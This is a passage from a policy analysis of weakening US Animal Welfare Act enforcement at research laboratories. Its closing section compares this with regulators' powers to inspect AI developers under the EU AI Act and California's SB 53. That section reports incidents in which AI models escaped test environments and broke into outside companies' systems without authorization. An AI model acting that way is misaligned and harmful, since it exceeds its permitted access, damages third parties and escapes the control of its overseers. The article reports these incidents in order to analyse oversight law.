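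That result is uncertain. The paper's standard error implies that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 52 percent. The model also explained very little of the variation between laboratories, and Goodman and colleagues advised caution.

Still, the adjustment suggests that size doesn't explain everything. In the model, 100 more animals were associated with only 0.2 percent more citations, so the average difference of about 3,100 animals accounts for only about 6 percent more citations. However, the number of animals is a crude measure of size. A laboratory that operates on 500 monkeys has more chances to break a serious rule than one that houses 5,000 guinea pigs, and the model did not include species, surgery, or the number of protocols.

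The kinds of citation are more revealing than the total.

| Subject of the citation | Accredited: citations per laboratory | Other laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Animal care committee | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Records and sanitation | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Housing and handling | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Veterinary care | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Staff qualifications | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Accredited laboratories had about twice as many citations about housing and handling as unaccredited ones, but the two groups hardly differed in citations about committees. A difference in size would produce this pattern, because more animals and rooms mean more things can go wrong, while every laboratory has one committee whatever its size. An accreditation process that is better at checking paperwork than cages would also produce it, and in the adjusted figures accredited laboratories still had about 75 percent more citations for housing and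 handling.

The best test would be to follow the same laboratories before and after AAALAC accredited them, but Goodman and colleagues left out the 59 laboratories whose accreditation status changed during the two years.

Americans for Medical Progress, a group that supports animal research, told *Science* that Rise for Animals had exaggerated how serious the violations were and given misleading percentages. The first objection is weak, because the analysis counted only the two most serious classes of citation. The group also conceded that accreditation is "not a magic guarantee that nothing will ever go wrong." Rise for Animals replied that accredited laboratories had most of the serious citations even though inspectors had examined them less thoroughly since 2019. This is a fair point, and it suggests that the recent figures understate violations at accredited laboratories.

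APHIS needed evidence that accredited laboratories are safer, and the figures contain none. They also don't prove that accreditation makes laboratories worse, or that it fails to make them better. If size explains the whole difference, an hour of inspection should find about as many problems at an accredited laboratory as elsewhere, and APHIS gains nothing by moving hours away from it. If size explains only part of the difference, APHIS has been moving hours away from the laboratories where inspectors would find more problems.

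Accredited laboratories were 38 percent of the laboratories in the 2014 paper and 42 percent in the later analysis, although the Harvard Animal Law & Policy Clinic described them as a majority. But if they still have about 70 percent of the covered animals, most of the animals that APHIS is supposed to check are in laboratories that qualify for partial inspections.

### The primate ruling of 2023

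The policy first came before a judge in the lawsuit over primate standards. On March 23, 2023, Judge Julie Rubin of the federal district court in Maryland ruled that the USDA had acted arbitrarily when it refused the groups' petition. Rubin wrote that a refusal needs only a reasoned explanation, but "surely, it must be truthful." The USDA had told the public that inspectors looked at everything, while telling inspectors at accredited laboratories not to.

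Elizabeth Goldentyer, the APHIS official who had signed the refusal, said in a declaration that the sentence about "all areas" described the inspection process as a whole, not each visit. Rubin would not accept this as a clarification, because it changed the factual basis for the refusal. The USDA had also failed to answer any of the 10,137 public comments on the petition, 71 percent of which supported it.

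Rubin doubted that Congress had meant inspectors' workload to influence how the USDA protects animals, and she called partial inspections "a severely abridged version of proper, full annual inspections." But the groups had challenged only the refusal of their petition, so the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland ordered the USDA to reconsider the petition and left the inspection policy in place.

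### The challenge to the policy itself

The groups had already filed a second lawsuit challenging the policy on April 5, 2022. They argued that a partial visit does not satisfy the Act's yearly inspection requirement, that APHIS had handed part of its job to a private body, and that it had no good reason to do so.

Rubin dismissed the case on March 21, 2024, without deciding any of this, because the groups had not shown an injury of their own and so lacked standing. They said they relied on inspection reports for their work and that partial inspections deprived them of information. Rubin answered that the Act requires APHIS to publish its reports, which it was doing, but gives nobody a right to fuller ones. Cancelling the policy might not have helped the groups either, since they had not asked for an order requiring full inspections.

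The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland gave a second ground for dismissal, which was that the policy was not a "final agency action". Courts can review only final agency actions, meaning those that settle somebody's rights or duties. Judge Rubin saw the policy as guidance to inspectors that did not change laboratories' legal duties.

On July 22, 2025, the Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal because the groups lacked standing, and did not discuss the second ground. It agreed with Rubin about the Act's publication rule, which does not specify what an inspection report must contain. The decision is unpublished, so it does not bind later Fourth Circuit panels.

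So no court has ruled on whether a partial visit satisfies the duty to inspect each year. In her 2023 opinion, Rubin described full inspections as required by the Act, but in her 2024 opinion she noted that the Act does not define "inspection" or contain the phrase "full annual inspection".

APHIS can argue that examining a laboratory's records counts as inspecting it, and that the Act lets the Secretary decide which inspections are necessary. The groups can answer that this discretion applies to inspections in general, while the sentence about laboratories is a command: the Secretary "shall inspect each research facility at least once each year." The Act also requires each laboratory to show "upon inspection" that it is following the law, which it can hardly do if the inspector looks at only a third of it. Before 2019, APHIS itself counted only a routine inspection towards the yearly duty.

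The advocacy groups' reading seems better, but it is hard to see who could get a court to rule on it. The animals cannot sue, accredited laboratories benefit from the policy, and the groups have lost on standing. Congress could settle the matter by defining "inspect".

### Is the policy still in force?

APHIS does not appear to have withdrawn the policy, but it never announced the policy and might not announce a withdrawal either. The agency's public page on inspections describes focused visits as a response to complaints or to allegations of unlicensed activity.

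Inspection reports suggest that APHIS has continued the practice in some form. AAALAC International (2025) confirmed in a letter that a site in Alice, Texas, owned by Inotiv, the parent company of the beagle breeder Envigo, first gained accreditation on June 20, 2025. On July 7, APHIS made a routine inspection under the site's research registration. The next visit listed by the company was on April 14, 2026, when APHIS made a focused inspection under the same registration and counted no animals.

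One would expect this if the policy still applied, but there are other explanations. The site may have had no research animals that day, and APHIS gave no reason for the narrower visit. Inspectors also made a routine inspection under the site's other certificate that day, and cited the site because a macaque had injured a toe while staff were handling it for sedation.

APHIS made a focused inspection of UC Davis in July 2025 and a routine inspection of UCLA in February 2026. Goodman and colleagues report that the University of California has required all its campuses to have AAALAC accreditation. If it still does, the UCLA visit was an exception to APHIS's policy of partial inspections for accredited laboratories, unless UCLA asked for a full inspection or inspectors found enough problems to widen a partial one.

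The national totals also suggest that APHIS no longer applies the policy everywhere. In 2025, APHIS made about 328 focused inspections across all types of business covered by the Act. If 42 percent of the 770 laboratories with covered animals were accredited, one focused inspection of each would have accounted for about 323 of that total, leaving about five for complaints and return visits nationwide. Either many accredited laboratories had a full inspection that year, or APHIS counts their yearly visits under another heading.

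In late 2026, some accredited laboratories probably still get partial inspections while others get full ones. Kevin Shea, a former head of APHIS, told *Science* in 2025 that it was "inevitable" that the agency would rely more on AAALAC as it lost inspectors.

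## Fines and inspector numbers since the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling

APHIS has been losing inspectors, and its fines have also fallen. In fiscal 2024 it obtained about $1.07 million in fines under the Act, $461,675 from settlements and $606,583 through formal proceedings, according to the Congressional Research Service. In fiscal 2025 it obtained $5,500, according to APHIS's *Enforcement Summaries*. Inspectors were still finding violations in fiscal 2025, when APHIS opened 240 cases and sent 275 official warnings, about twice as many as the year before.

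The change affects every kind of business under the Act, but it matters most for laboratories because APHIS has few other ways to penalize them.

### Which penalties reach a laboratory

APHIS investigates when a business has not corrected its violations, according to its *Animal Welfare Act Enforcement*. Many cases end with a warning or a settlement. In serious or chronic cases, USDA lawyers file a complaint with an administrative law judge, a department official who decides cases without a jury. A business that loses can appeal within the department and then, within 60 days of the final order, to a federal appeals court.

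Most of the penalties are in section 2149 of title 7, the U.S. Code's *Violations by licensees* (2024).

| Sanction | What it does | Does it reach a research facility? |
|---|---|---|
| Official warning | Records an alleged violation | Yes |
| Settlement | Usually a reduced fine, in return for giving up a hearing | Yes |
| Fine after a hearing | Up to $10,000 per violation, per day | Yes |
| Cease-and-desist order | Orders the business to stop, with a fine of $1,500 a day for knowingly disobeying | Yes |
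| Confiscation | Removes a suffering animal | Only if research no longer needs the animal |
| Licence suspension or revocation | Stops the licensed business | No |
| Criminal penalties under section 2149 | Up to a year in prison and a $2,500 fine | No |

The Congressional Research Service includes suspending or revoking registrations among APHIS's powers, but section 2149 mentions only licences.

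Each day of a violation counts separately toward the fine, so a laboratory that left one enclosure broken for 30 days could in theory owe $300,000. But the inspector general's auditors found that APHIS discounted fines heavily, and the 39 settlements in fiscal 2024 averaged less than $12,000.

A warning carries no fine. APHIS describes it as only a notice of what the law requires, not a penalty or an enforcement action.

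### *SEC v. Jarkesy*

The Supreme Court ruling that put these fines in doubt came from a securities fraud case. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, accused a hedge fund manager, George Jarkesy, of misleading investors. It brought the case before one of its own administrative law judges and fined Jarkesy and an investment firm $300,000. On June 27, 2024, the Court ruled 6–3 in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that Jarkesy and the firm had a right to a jury trial.

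The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in "suits at common law", which roughly means the kinds of case that English courts decided with juries in the eighteenth century. The majority first considered the fine, which was meant to punish and deter, not to return money to investors. Historically, only a court that used juries could impose such a penalty. The majority also found that securities fraud closely resembles ordinary fraud, over which people had sued one another for centuries.

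Under an exception for "public rights", Congress may let an agency decide matters such as customs duties and immigration. The majority held that the SEC's fraud case did not fall within this exception.

The USDA fines laboratories much as the SEC fined Jarkesy. The department's own lawyers bring the case, its own judge hears it, and the fine is meant to deter. A laboratory could therefore argue that it too is entitled to a jury.

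If that argument succeeded, APHIS would be worse off than the SEC, which can take a fraud case to an ordinary federal court and let a jury decide. Under section 2149, the Secretary of Agriculture sets the fine, and the Attorney General goes to court only to collect an unpaid fine. The section has no procedure for asking a jury to set the fine.

### Why the ruling may not apply to animal welfare

Delcianna Winders, the law professor who commented on the Neuralink investigation, thinks the ruling does not apply to the Act. Unlike fraud, breaking federal animal welfare rules was not a recognized wrong when the United States was founded. Winders called such violations "kind of the epitome of a public right" in Courthouse News' *Study says Supreme Court ruling led to less Animal Welfare Act enforcement* (2025).

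An older Supreme Court case, *Atlas Roofing* (1977), supports this. The Court let the government fine employers for unsafe workplaces without a jury. The *Jarkesy* majority did not overrule that decision, explaining that Congress had created the workplace safety duties itself rather than borrowing them from the common law. Rules about cage floors and veterinary care look much more like workplace safety rules than like rules against fraud.

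In August 2025 a federal court in North Carolina ruled that *Jarkesy* does not apply to fines under the Horse Protection Act, Courthouse News reported. That law deals with "soring", in which trainers hurt a horse's legs to make it step higher in shows. The USDA enforces it through the same system of administrative judges as the Animal Welfare Act. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but a court that accepted its conclusion would have little reason to treat Animal Welfare Act fines differently.

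The argument for keeping the fines seems stronger, but courts could still reject it. The majority gave great weight to the punitive purpose of the SEC's fine, and the Act's fines share that purpose. As of October 2025, the Supreme Court had not taken a case that would settle the question for the Act.

### From 63 fines to five

The Animal Welfare Institute studied what happened after the ruling, using records from January 2020 to August 2025 in APHIS's online enforcement database. The database had broken links, mislabelled actions and wrong attachments, so the group added documents from the USDA judges' website and the legal database Westlaw, according to Faunalytics' *Trends In Animal Welfare Act Enforcement In The United States*.

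APHIS issued 63 fines in the 14 months before *Jarkesy* and five in the 14 months after it. It issued no fines in 11 of those later months, and none of the five was against a research facility. Official warnings rose from 66 percent of APHIS's actions in the year before the ruling to 91 percent in the year after.

The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because APHIS issued unusually many fines just before the ruling. The group split each year into two periods at June 27, the date of the decision. From 2021 on, APHIS issued between 8 and 22 fines in most of these periods, but 38 in the period that ended the day before *Jarkesy*. At the more typical rate, it would have issued roughly 19 to 51 fines in 14 months. The actual total of five is still far below that, and below the number APHIS issued over a similar stretch of the pandemic, when it had cut back routine inspections.

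Official totals cover a longer period. The table's figures for 2016 to 2018 come from the Animal Welfare Institute's *Administration Persists with Deconstruction of Animal Welfare Act*. The institute pieced together the 2018 totals itself.

| Fiscal year | Official warnings | Settlements | Orders and decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 192 | 32 | 39 |
| 2017 | 157 | 13 | 35 |
| 2018 | 44 | 10 | 11 |
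| 2024 | 134 | 39 | 19 |
| 2025 | 275 | 1 | 8 |

### How much of the drop the ruling explains

The Animal Welfare Institute presented its findings as a correlation. It noted that enforcement had already declined during the first Trump administration, that the number of inspectors was falling, and that it was too early to judge the second Trump administration. Elsewhere in the study, it made the stronger claim that the data "suggest that the Jarkesy decision had a chilling effect".

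The timing supports the view that the Supreme Court's ruling caused the drop in fines. Fines fell from 38 in the first part of 2024 to four in the second, so almost all of the drop came before the change of president in January 2025. A shortage of inspectors is also a poor explanation, because it should have reduced warnings as well as fines. Both fell in 2018, when APHIS did less of everything. In 2025, warnings doubled while fines nearly disappeared, so APHIS was still handling cases but closing them differently.

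Yet APHIS did not stop fining people in general. Its enforcement branch also handles plant imports, livestock disease and border inspections, and in fiscal 2025 it collected $869,947 in settlements. The amounts that APHIS lists for those other programmes account for all of it:

$791,422 + $65,775 + $12,750 = $869,947.

That leaves nothing for animal welfare. Subtracting in the same way leaves one animal welfare settlement out of 487, evidently the one in which an exhibitor gave up a licence and paid no money. APHIS also defended a $210,000 penalty on appeal, for moving horses between states without proper papers. It obtained $19,180 in fines under the Horse Protection Act, more than three times the amount under the Animal Welfare Act.

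Businesses can still settle after *Jarkesy*, since they can waive a jury trial just as they can waive a hearing. The ruling may have weakened APHIS's position, because a company has less reason to pay if it doubts that the agency could win a fine. But importers could have raised the same doubt, and hundreds of them paid. Most of those were small border cases, averaging about $1,700 each, which hardly anyone would take to court. A laboratory with lawyers on staff is more likely to contest a fine.

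The ruling therefore probably started the drop, but it did not require APHIS to go so far. Sixteen months after the ruling, a USDA spokesperson told Courthouse News that the department "continues to assess its authorities" and that warnings can be a useful way to encourage compliance.

### Laboratories with repeated citations

NAVS, the group that campaigns to end animal research, counts the laboratories fined rather than the number of fines. In 2023, the USDA fined 13 of the 90 laboratories it examined, and in 2024 four of 78, according to NAVS's *The 2025 Laboratory Animal Care Audit Is Coming*. The next edition, *Laboratory Animal Care Audit* (2026), which the group publicized in September, covers 92 laboratories that inspectors cited in 2025, none of which the USDA fined.

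The group classes 45 of the 92 as repeat offenders, or 49 percent. The year before, it was 29 of 78, or 37 percent, according to Faunalytics' *Audit Reveals Widespread Animal Suffering In U.S. Labs*. Laboratories may have become more careless once the fines stopped, or the share may have risen because the audit, now in its third year, draws on two earlier years of citations, while the previous edition drew on only one.

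The total number of cited laboratories barely changed, from 90 to 78 to 92. If fines had been preventing many violations, one might expect a clear increase by now. The lack of one is weak evidence, though, because APHIS had fewer inspectors to find violations in 2025 and some accredited laboratories were getting only partial inspections.

Even a serious case can now end in a warning, as one did for Alpha Genesis, a company that sells monkeys and experiments on them. In November 2024, 22 of its monkeys died, and APHIS considered the deaths preventable. If APHIS had treated each death as a violation, the maximum fine would have been $220,000. It instead sent an official warning, the company's third since 2014 for violations that included deaths and escapes, according to LegalReader's *New Analysis* (2025). The first two warnings may well have come before *Jarkesy*, so the ruling may not explain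 the whole pattern.

### How many inspectors are left

Published counts of inspectors range from 130 down to about 70, partly because they include different people.

| Date | Count | Who is included |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | 130 | Inspectors and their supervisors |
| March 24, 2025 | 115 | Inspectors and their supervisors |
| August 2025 | 77 | Inspectors |
| October 2025 | About 70 | Inspectors |
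| September 2026 | 98 | Inspectors who took a refresher course |

The first two figures come from the Congressional Research Service, which also reports that the whole Animal Care staff shrank from 221 to 191. The CM Law Library Blog cites ScienceInsider for the figure of 77, and Courthouse News gives the figure of about 70.

APHIS probably lost a dozen or so inspectors in the first eight months of 2025, on top of heavier losses in earlier years. The table shows a drop of 53 in about a year, from 130 to 77, but this almost certainly overstates the loss because the higher count seems to include supervisors. According to the Animal Welfare Institute, the agency lost 15 percent of its inspectors in 2025. If 77 were left after that, there had been about 90 at the start of the year. That is 40 below the count of 130, and 77 is 38 below the count of 115, so the counts are consistent if supervisors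 make up the difference. The institute puts the total decline over several years at more than a third.

The USDA seems to have published no inspector headcount for 2026. The nearest figure is the 98 inspectors it reported training in a September announcement, reproduced in WTAQ's *USDA Announces Actions Marking New Era of Companion Animal Welfare* (2026). The USDA also reported hiring 12 veterinarians, but adding them all to the 77 gives only 89, so the 98 may include supervisors, other new inspectors, or people who have since left. Staffing has probably recovered a little, although APHIS as a whole lost 17 percent of its staff between 2025 and 2026, according to Poultry Producer's *USDA Budget Plan Reshapes Agency Funding and Enforcement Priorities*.

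Meanwhile, the inspectors had more places to visit. The number of licensees and registrants rose from 11,785 in 2021 to more than 17,500 in 2024, while inspections rose more slowly, from 7,670 to around 9,700. If 77 inspectors did as many inspections as were done in fiscal 2024, each would make about 126 a year, or about one every two working days, including travel and writing the report.

Congress has not provided money for many more inspectors. The spending package for fiscal 2027 keeps funding for enforcement of the Act at the previous year's level of $37.25 million, according to Humane World Action Fund (2026). The appropriations committee also told the USDA to report on its enforcement.

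Laboratories are partly protected from the inspector shortage because the Act requires APHIS to visit them every year, while it can postpone visits to zoos. But inspectors with too many sites can still shorten their visits. According to NAVS (2025), inspectors sometimes spend only a few hours a year at a laboratory and rely heavily on its own reports.

### The 2026 campaign for dogs

In 2026 the USDA announced a large increase in enforcement, nearly all of it directed at dog breeders. In February it launched a joint effort with three other departments against breeders with chronic violations and against dogfighting (USDA, 2026). On September 21, Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins reported that APHIS had carried out more than 2,000 inspections of dog breeders and brokers that year. It had also denied or terminated eight breeders' licences, suspended six, revoked five, and issued 15 official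 warnings. The USDA claimed to have more than doubled its enforcement actions compared with past years.

The announcement listed no fines. It relied mainly on licences, which *Jarkesy* leaves alone but which a laboratory doesn't need.

Three parts of the announcement could still affect laboratories:

- The USDA plans to propose new standards for dogs in 2027, after receiving 7,522 unique public comments, and the subjects under review include the use of dogs in research.
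- A new unit, the Animal Protection Bureau, will carry out targeted compliance reviews and coordinate investigations. It works on the whole Act, although the USDA described its purpose mostly in terms of companion animals and unlicensed businesses.
- Inspectors have gone back to photographing violations. Nothing in the announcement limits this to breeders.

The standards are the most concrete of the three, but dogs make up less than 6 percent of the covered animals in laboratories. None of the three gives APHIS a new penalty.

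### "Not required to enforce"

On October 6, 2026, Rollins said in Iowa that earlier administrations would inspect a breeder, perhaps fine it, and leave, and that "those days are over." Within two weeks, USDA lawyers were arguing in court that the department does not have to enforce the Act at all, according to the Cherokee Chronicle Times article *U.S. Department of Agriculture argues it’s not required to enforce Animal Welfare*.

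The ASPCA had brought the case in September 2024 over licences for three Iowa dog breeders. It alleges that the USDA has an informal policy of not enforcing the Act. The USDA's lawyers denied this and argued that none of the Act's enforcement provisions is mandatory and that the agency alone decides when to use them. The case was still pending in late October.

Rollins and the lawyers did not strictly contradict each other, since an agency can choose to do something it has no duty to do. The lawyers' reading also fits section 2149, under which the Secretary "may" suspend a licence and "may" order a business to stop, and a violator "may be assessed" a fine. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that whether to penalize someone is presumptively for the agency to decide, and courts have since been reluctant to make agencies do so.

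The Iowa case does not involve a laboratory, but the USDA's argument applies fully to laboratories. The Act says that the Secretary "shall" inspect them every year. If the USDA is right, APHIS must inspect each laboratory, but its only duty when it finds violations is to keep returning until the laboratory has corrected them.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could remove the doubt about fines by rewriting the penalty section. Two bills were before it in October 2025, and neither appears to have become law.

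The Better CARE for Animals Act would let the Justice Department work with the USDA and take faster legal action against violators, according to AAVS's *Support the Better CARE for Animals Act!*. If that includes suing for fines in federal court, it would largely solve the *Jarkesy* problem, because the laboratory could have a jury there. Prosecutors with the time and interest to act could also seek fines even when APHIS was reluctant to.

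Goldie's Act would require the USDA to inspect more often, help suffering animals, penalize violations and contact local police. Mandatory penalties would answer the USDA's argument about discretion, but they would not help if a court decided that the fines require a jury trial.

The Animal Welfare Institute has long supported a third bill, the Animal Welfare Enforcement Improvement Act, and in October 2025 it hoped the bill would be reintroduced. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

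### What an inspection achieves without a fine

Many laboratories correct a fault when an inspector finds it, or sooner. In January 2020 an inspector reported the deaths of three bats at Colorado State University, where staff had taken down a shade cloth for cleaning and found the bats dead inside it the next day. The university wrote new procedures and retrained its staff, according to *Toothless and 'paltry'* (Fobar, 2022). Such changes cost little, and a university gains nothing from the deaths of its bats. But Envigo's kennel floors were expensive to replace, and the company had still not fixed them after ten months of citations.

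Publicity gives some laboratories another reason to comply. UW–Madison's *February 4, 2025* describes three citations and points out that university staff had found, reported and corrected each problem before the inspectors came. UC Davis' *Animal Care Program Openness Statement* lists the results of each inspection, including a critical report on an incident that the university had reported itself and asked an outside expert to review.

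Both are public universities with students, donors and state open records laws to consider. Far fewer people follow a private company that sells antibodies or tests drugs for other companies. Its inspection reports are also in APHIS's database, but somebody has to look for them. Inspectors had reported poor treatment at Santa Cruz Biotechnology for years before the company lost anything.

Research funders could impose a much larger penalty than APHIS by withdrawing their money. Winders argues that if the government will not regulate laboratories properly, it should stop paying for their experiments. Universities would fear losing federal money, but a company that takes none would face no such pressure unless its investors or customers cared about violations.

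Prosecutors are also taking more interest in animal welfare. Crowell & Moring's *What New Animal Welfare Enforcement Push Means for Cos* describes a Justice Department plan that includes training for federal prosecutors and a "Tiger Team" to help with search warrants and seizures under the Act. The Envigo plea shows that prosecutors can use APHIS's reports to obtain a guilty plea even when the agency has imposed no fine, though they would need a different charge against a company that is only a research facility.

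APHIS can also still issue cease-and-desist orders, because *Jarkesy* was about fines and the right to a jury has never covered orders to stop doing something. A laboratory that knowingly disobeyed such an order would owe $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year, which is more than most laboratories ever paid in ordinary fines. But that daily charge is itself a fine, so a company could also challenge it under *Jarkesy*.

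A typical $12,000 settlement matters little to a large company, so the loss of these settlements weakens enforcement less than the loss of the threat that led companies to settle, a fine from a USDA judge. Santa Cruz agreed to pay a record fine and give up its registration while three complaints were pending before a USDA judge. A company in the same position today could reasonably doubt that the judge has the power to fine it, so it would have much less reason to agree to such terms.

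## Legal powers to inspect AI developers

APHIS can still enter animal laboratories, though it now rarely fines them. The EU, California and New York do not routinely inspect the companies that train the most capable AI models, and neither do the government institutes in Washington and London, which test models when developers let them. The European Commission can fine these companies hundreds of millions of euros but, unlike APHIS, has no clear power to enter their offices to see how they build and test a model. California and New York rely on published safety plans and incident reports.

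### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats general-purpose models and systems separately, and gives officials different powers over each. A general-purpose model is a trained program that can do many kinds of task. A system is a product built on a model, such as a chatbot.

The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act says carry "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the dangers, secure the model and report serious incidents. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models, order corrections and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, enforcement begins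 on August 2, 2027.

The Commission normally begins by asking for documents. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls these requests the foundation of enforcement, because the AI Office cannot judge a provider without reliable information about what its models can do and how it trained them. But officials rely on the provider to supply the documents, and they have to know what to ask for.

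The AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents are insufficient, according to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 92*. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Before an evaluation, it must consult a board of representatives from the member states. It can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code. The request must state its purpose and a deadline, so the provider knows that an evaluation is coming.

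Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, evaluators' access can include the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the computers that host it, and the ability to change its internal state while it runs. Evaluators may receive every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the provider to learn which weaknesses they are testing.

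Outside experts must be independent of the provider. Before appointing one, the Commission looks at shared ownership, staff and resources, and at any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. A provider can object to an expert but has no veto under the regulation.

Even the deepest access to a model is a limited way to check a company. An evaluator can test whether a model will attack a website today, but to learn whether employees ignored a warning about such attacks in May, the evaluator needs emails, test logs or someone willing to talk.

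### The size of the fines

The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The percentage takes over once turnover passes €500 million. For an invented developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million.

The Commission can fine a provider for refusing to provide documents or access to a model, as well as for breaking the Act's safety rules, but it must first find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The provider gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and can later challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

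In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before opening proceedings, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and an infringement seems likely on first examination. That would hurt a company about to launch a product, but it would have less effect on a model that a company is still testing and has no immediate plan to sell.

### Entry to premises

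The European Union added the power to enter premises through its Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026. This power is in a different part of the law from Article 92, which does not mention premises. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* correctly lists on-site inspections among the AI Office's new powers, but the power applies only to the office's supervision of certain AI systems, mainly those that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. For example, a company's chatbot qualifies if the company also made the model behind it.

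During such an inspection, officials may:

- enter the company's business premises, land or property in the Union;
- examine and copy its data and records;
- question staff and record the answers;
- seal rooms and records for as long as the inspection requires.

The inspections can be unannounced, because the amendment borrows that power from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), a law on product safety checks. If a company resists, national authorities must help the AI Office, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the office must get it. The judge can ask why the office suspects a violation and check that force would not be excessive, but cannot decide whether the inspection is needed.

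A company that refuses an inspection ordered by decision also faces daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily income or turnover. For the developer with €20 billion a year, that would be about €2.7 million a day.

These powers are strong but have two large gaps. The first is geographical. Officials cannot use this provision to enter the San Francisco building where an American developer trains its models, even if the developer has a sales or policy office in Dublin or Paris. A developer with its main laboratory in Paris is much more exposed to inspection.

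The second gap concerns the inspection's purpose. The rules on AI systems cover matters such as banned uses and telling people they are talking to a machine, and the detailed rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. The duty to assess whether a model might escape human control belongs to the rules on models. An official who enters to check a chatbot could find evidence about the underlying model, and the amendment allows the office to use what it collects for the purposes of the whole AI Act. But a company would surely object if the chatbot check looked like a pretext for inspecting the model.

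The amendment does not require the AI Office to visit anyone on a schedule. The office may inspect before opening a formal investigation, so it could make regular visits, but it would need the staff. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office still needed political backing, resources and technical expertise (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

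### The research exemption

AI models do many of their most worrying things before anyone outside the company can use them, and the AI Act is weakest at that stage. It does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider puts it on the market or into service, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A separate exemption covers models made and used only for scientific research. According to the Act's preamble, published by the Future of Life Institute, the law should support innovation and respect the freedom of science.

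The first exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. If a model accidentally escapes from a laboratory test and breaks into another company's computers, its developer can argue that it was not testing in real world conditions, so the exemption still applies.

The Commission reads its powers more broadly. It told Soares that the duties on advanced models apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement." Pre-training is the first and usually longest stage of training, so on this reading the duty to assess risks begins long before a sale. This makes sense, because a company can't assess a powerful model's risks if it starts only on the day of release.

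Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus. He described the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a product reaches the market. The exemption's wording favours the companies if they never release the model. Their position is weaker if the model was already on sale when they tested it, because the exemption covers only what happens before a model goes on sale.

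It is also unclear whether the EU AI Act covers models that a developer uses only internally. Staff may use a new model for months, to write software or do research, before the developer sells access to it. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes a company's own use "in the Union", so one can plausibly argue that it already covers a model used in a Paris office, but it might not cover the same model if it is used only in California.

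### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The dispute may soon have a test case. In July 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing. In September Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, after guessing credentials it treated as part of the exercise.

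Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission's first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. They covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

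On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of the two companies. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the exemption.

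That theory is promising for the Commission because it focuses on the company's precautions rather than the test, so the Commission would not have to show that the Act regulates every experiment. It could argue that a provider with powerful models on the European market must have a working process for assessing risk, and that three break-ins are evidence that the company's process is bad. It is very uncertain whether the Court of Justice would accept this argument.

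Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a provider can answer an order by saying it has fixed the problem or replaced the model. Pandit suggested that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until its provider fixes the safety problems. This would address the cause more directly than a ban on sales.

### California's SB 53

The United States has no general federal law that lets officials inspect an AI developer for safety. The most important state law is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to those that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including their affiliates' revenue.

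Such a company must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Before releasing a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. It can black out trade secrets and security details.

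The company therefore largely writes the rules it must obey. This gives it a reason to promise little, although customers, journalists and competitors can read even a vague framework.

SB 53 also requires developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The public can't obtain these summaries under the state's open records law.

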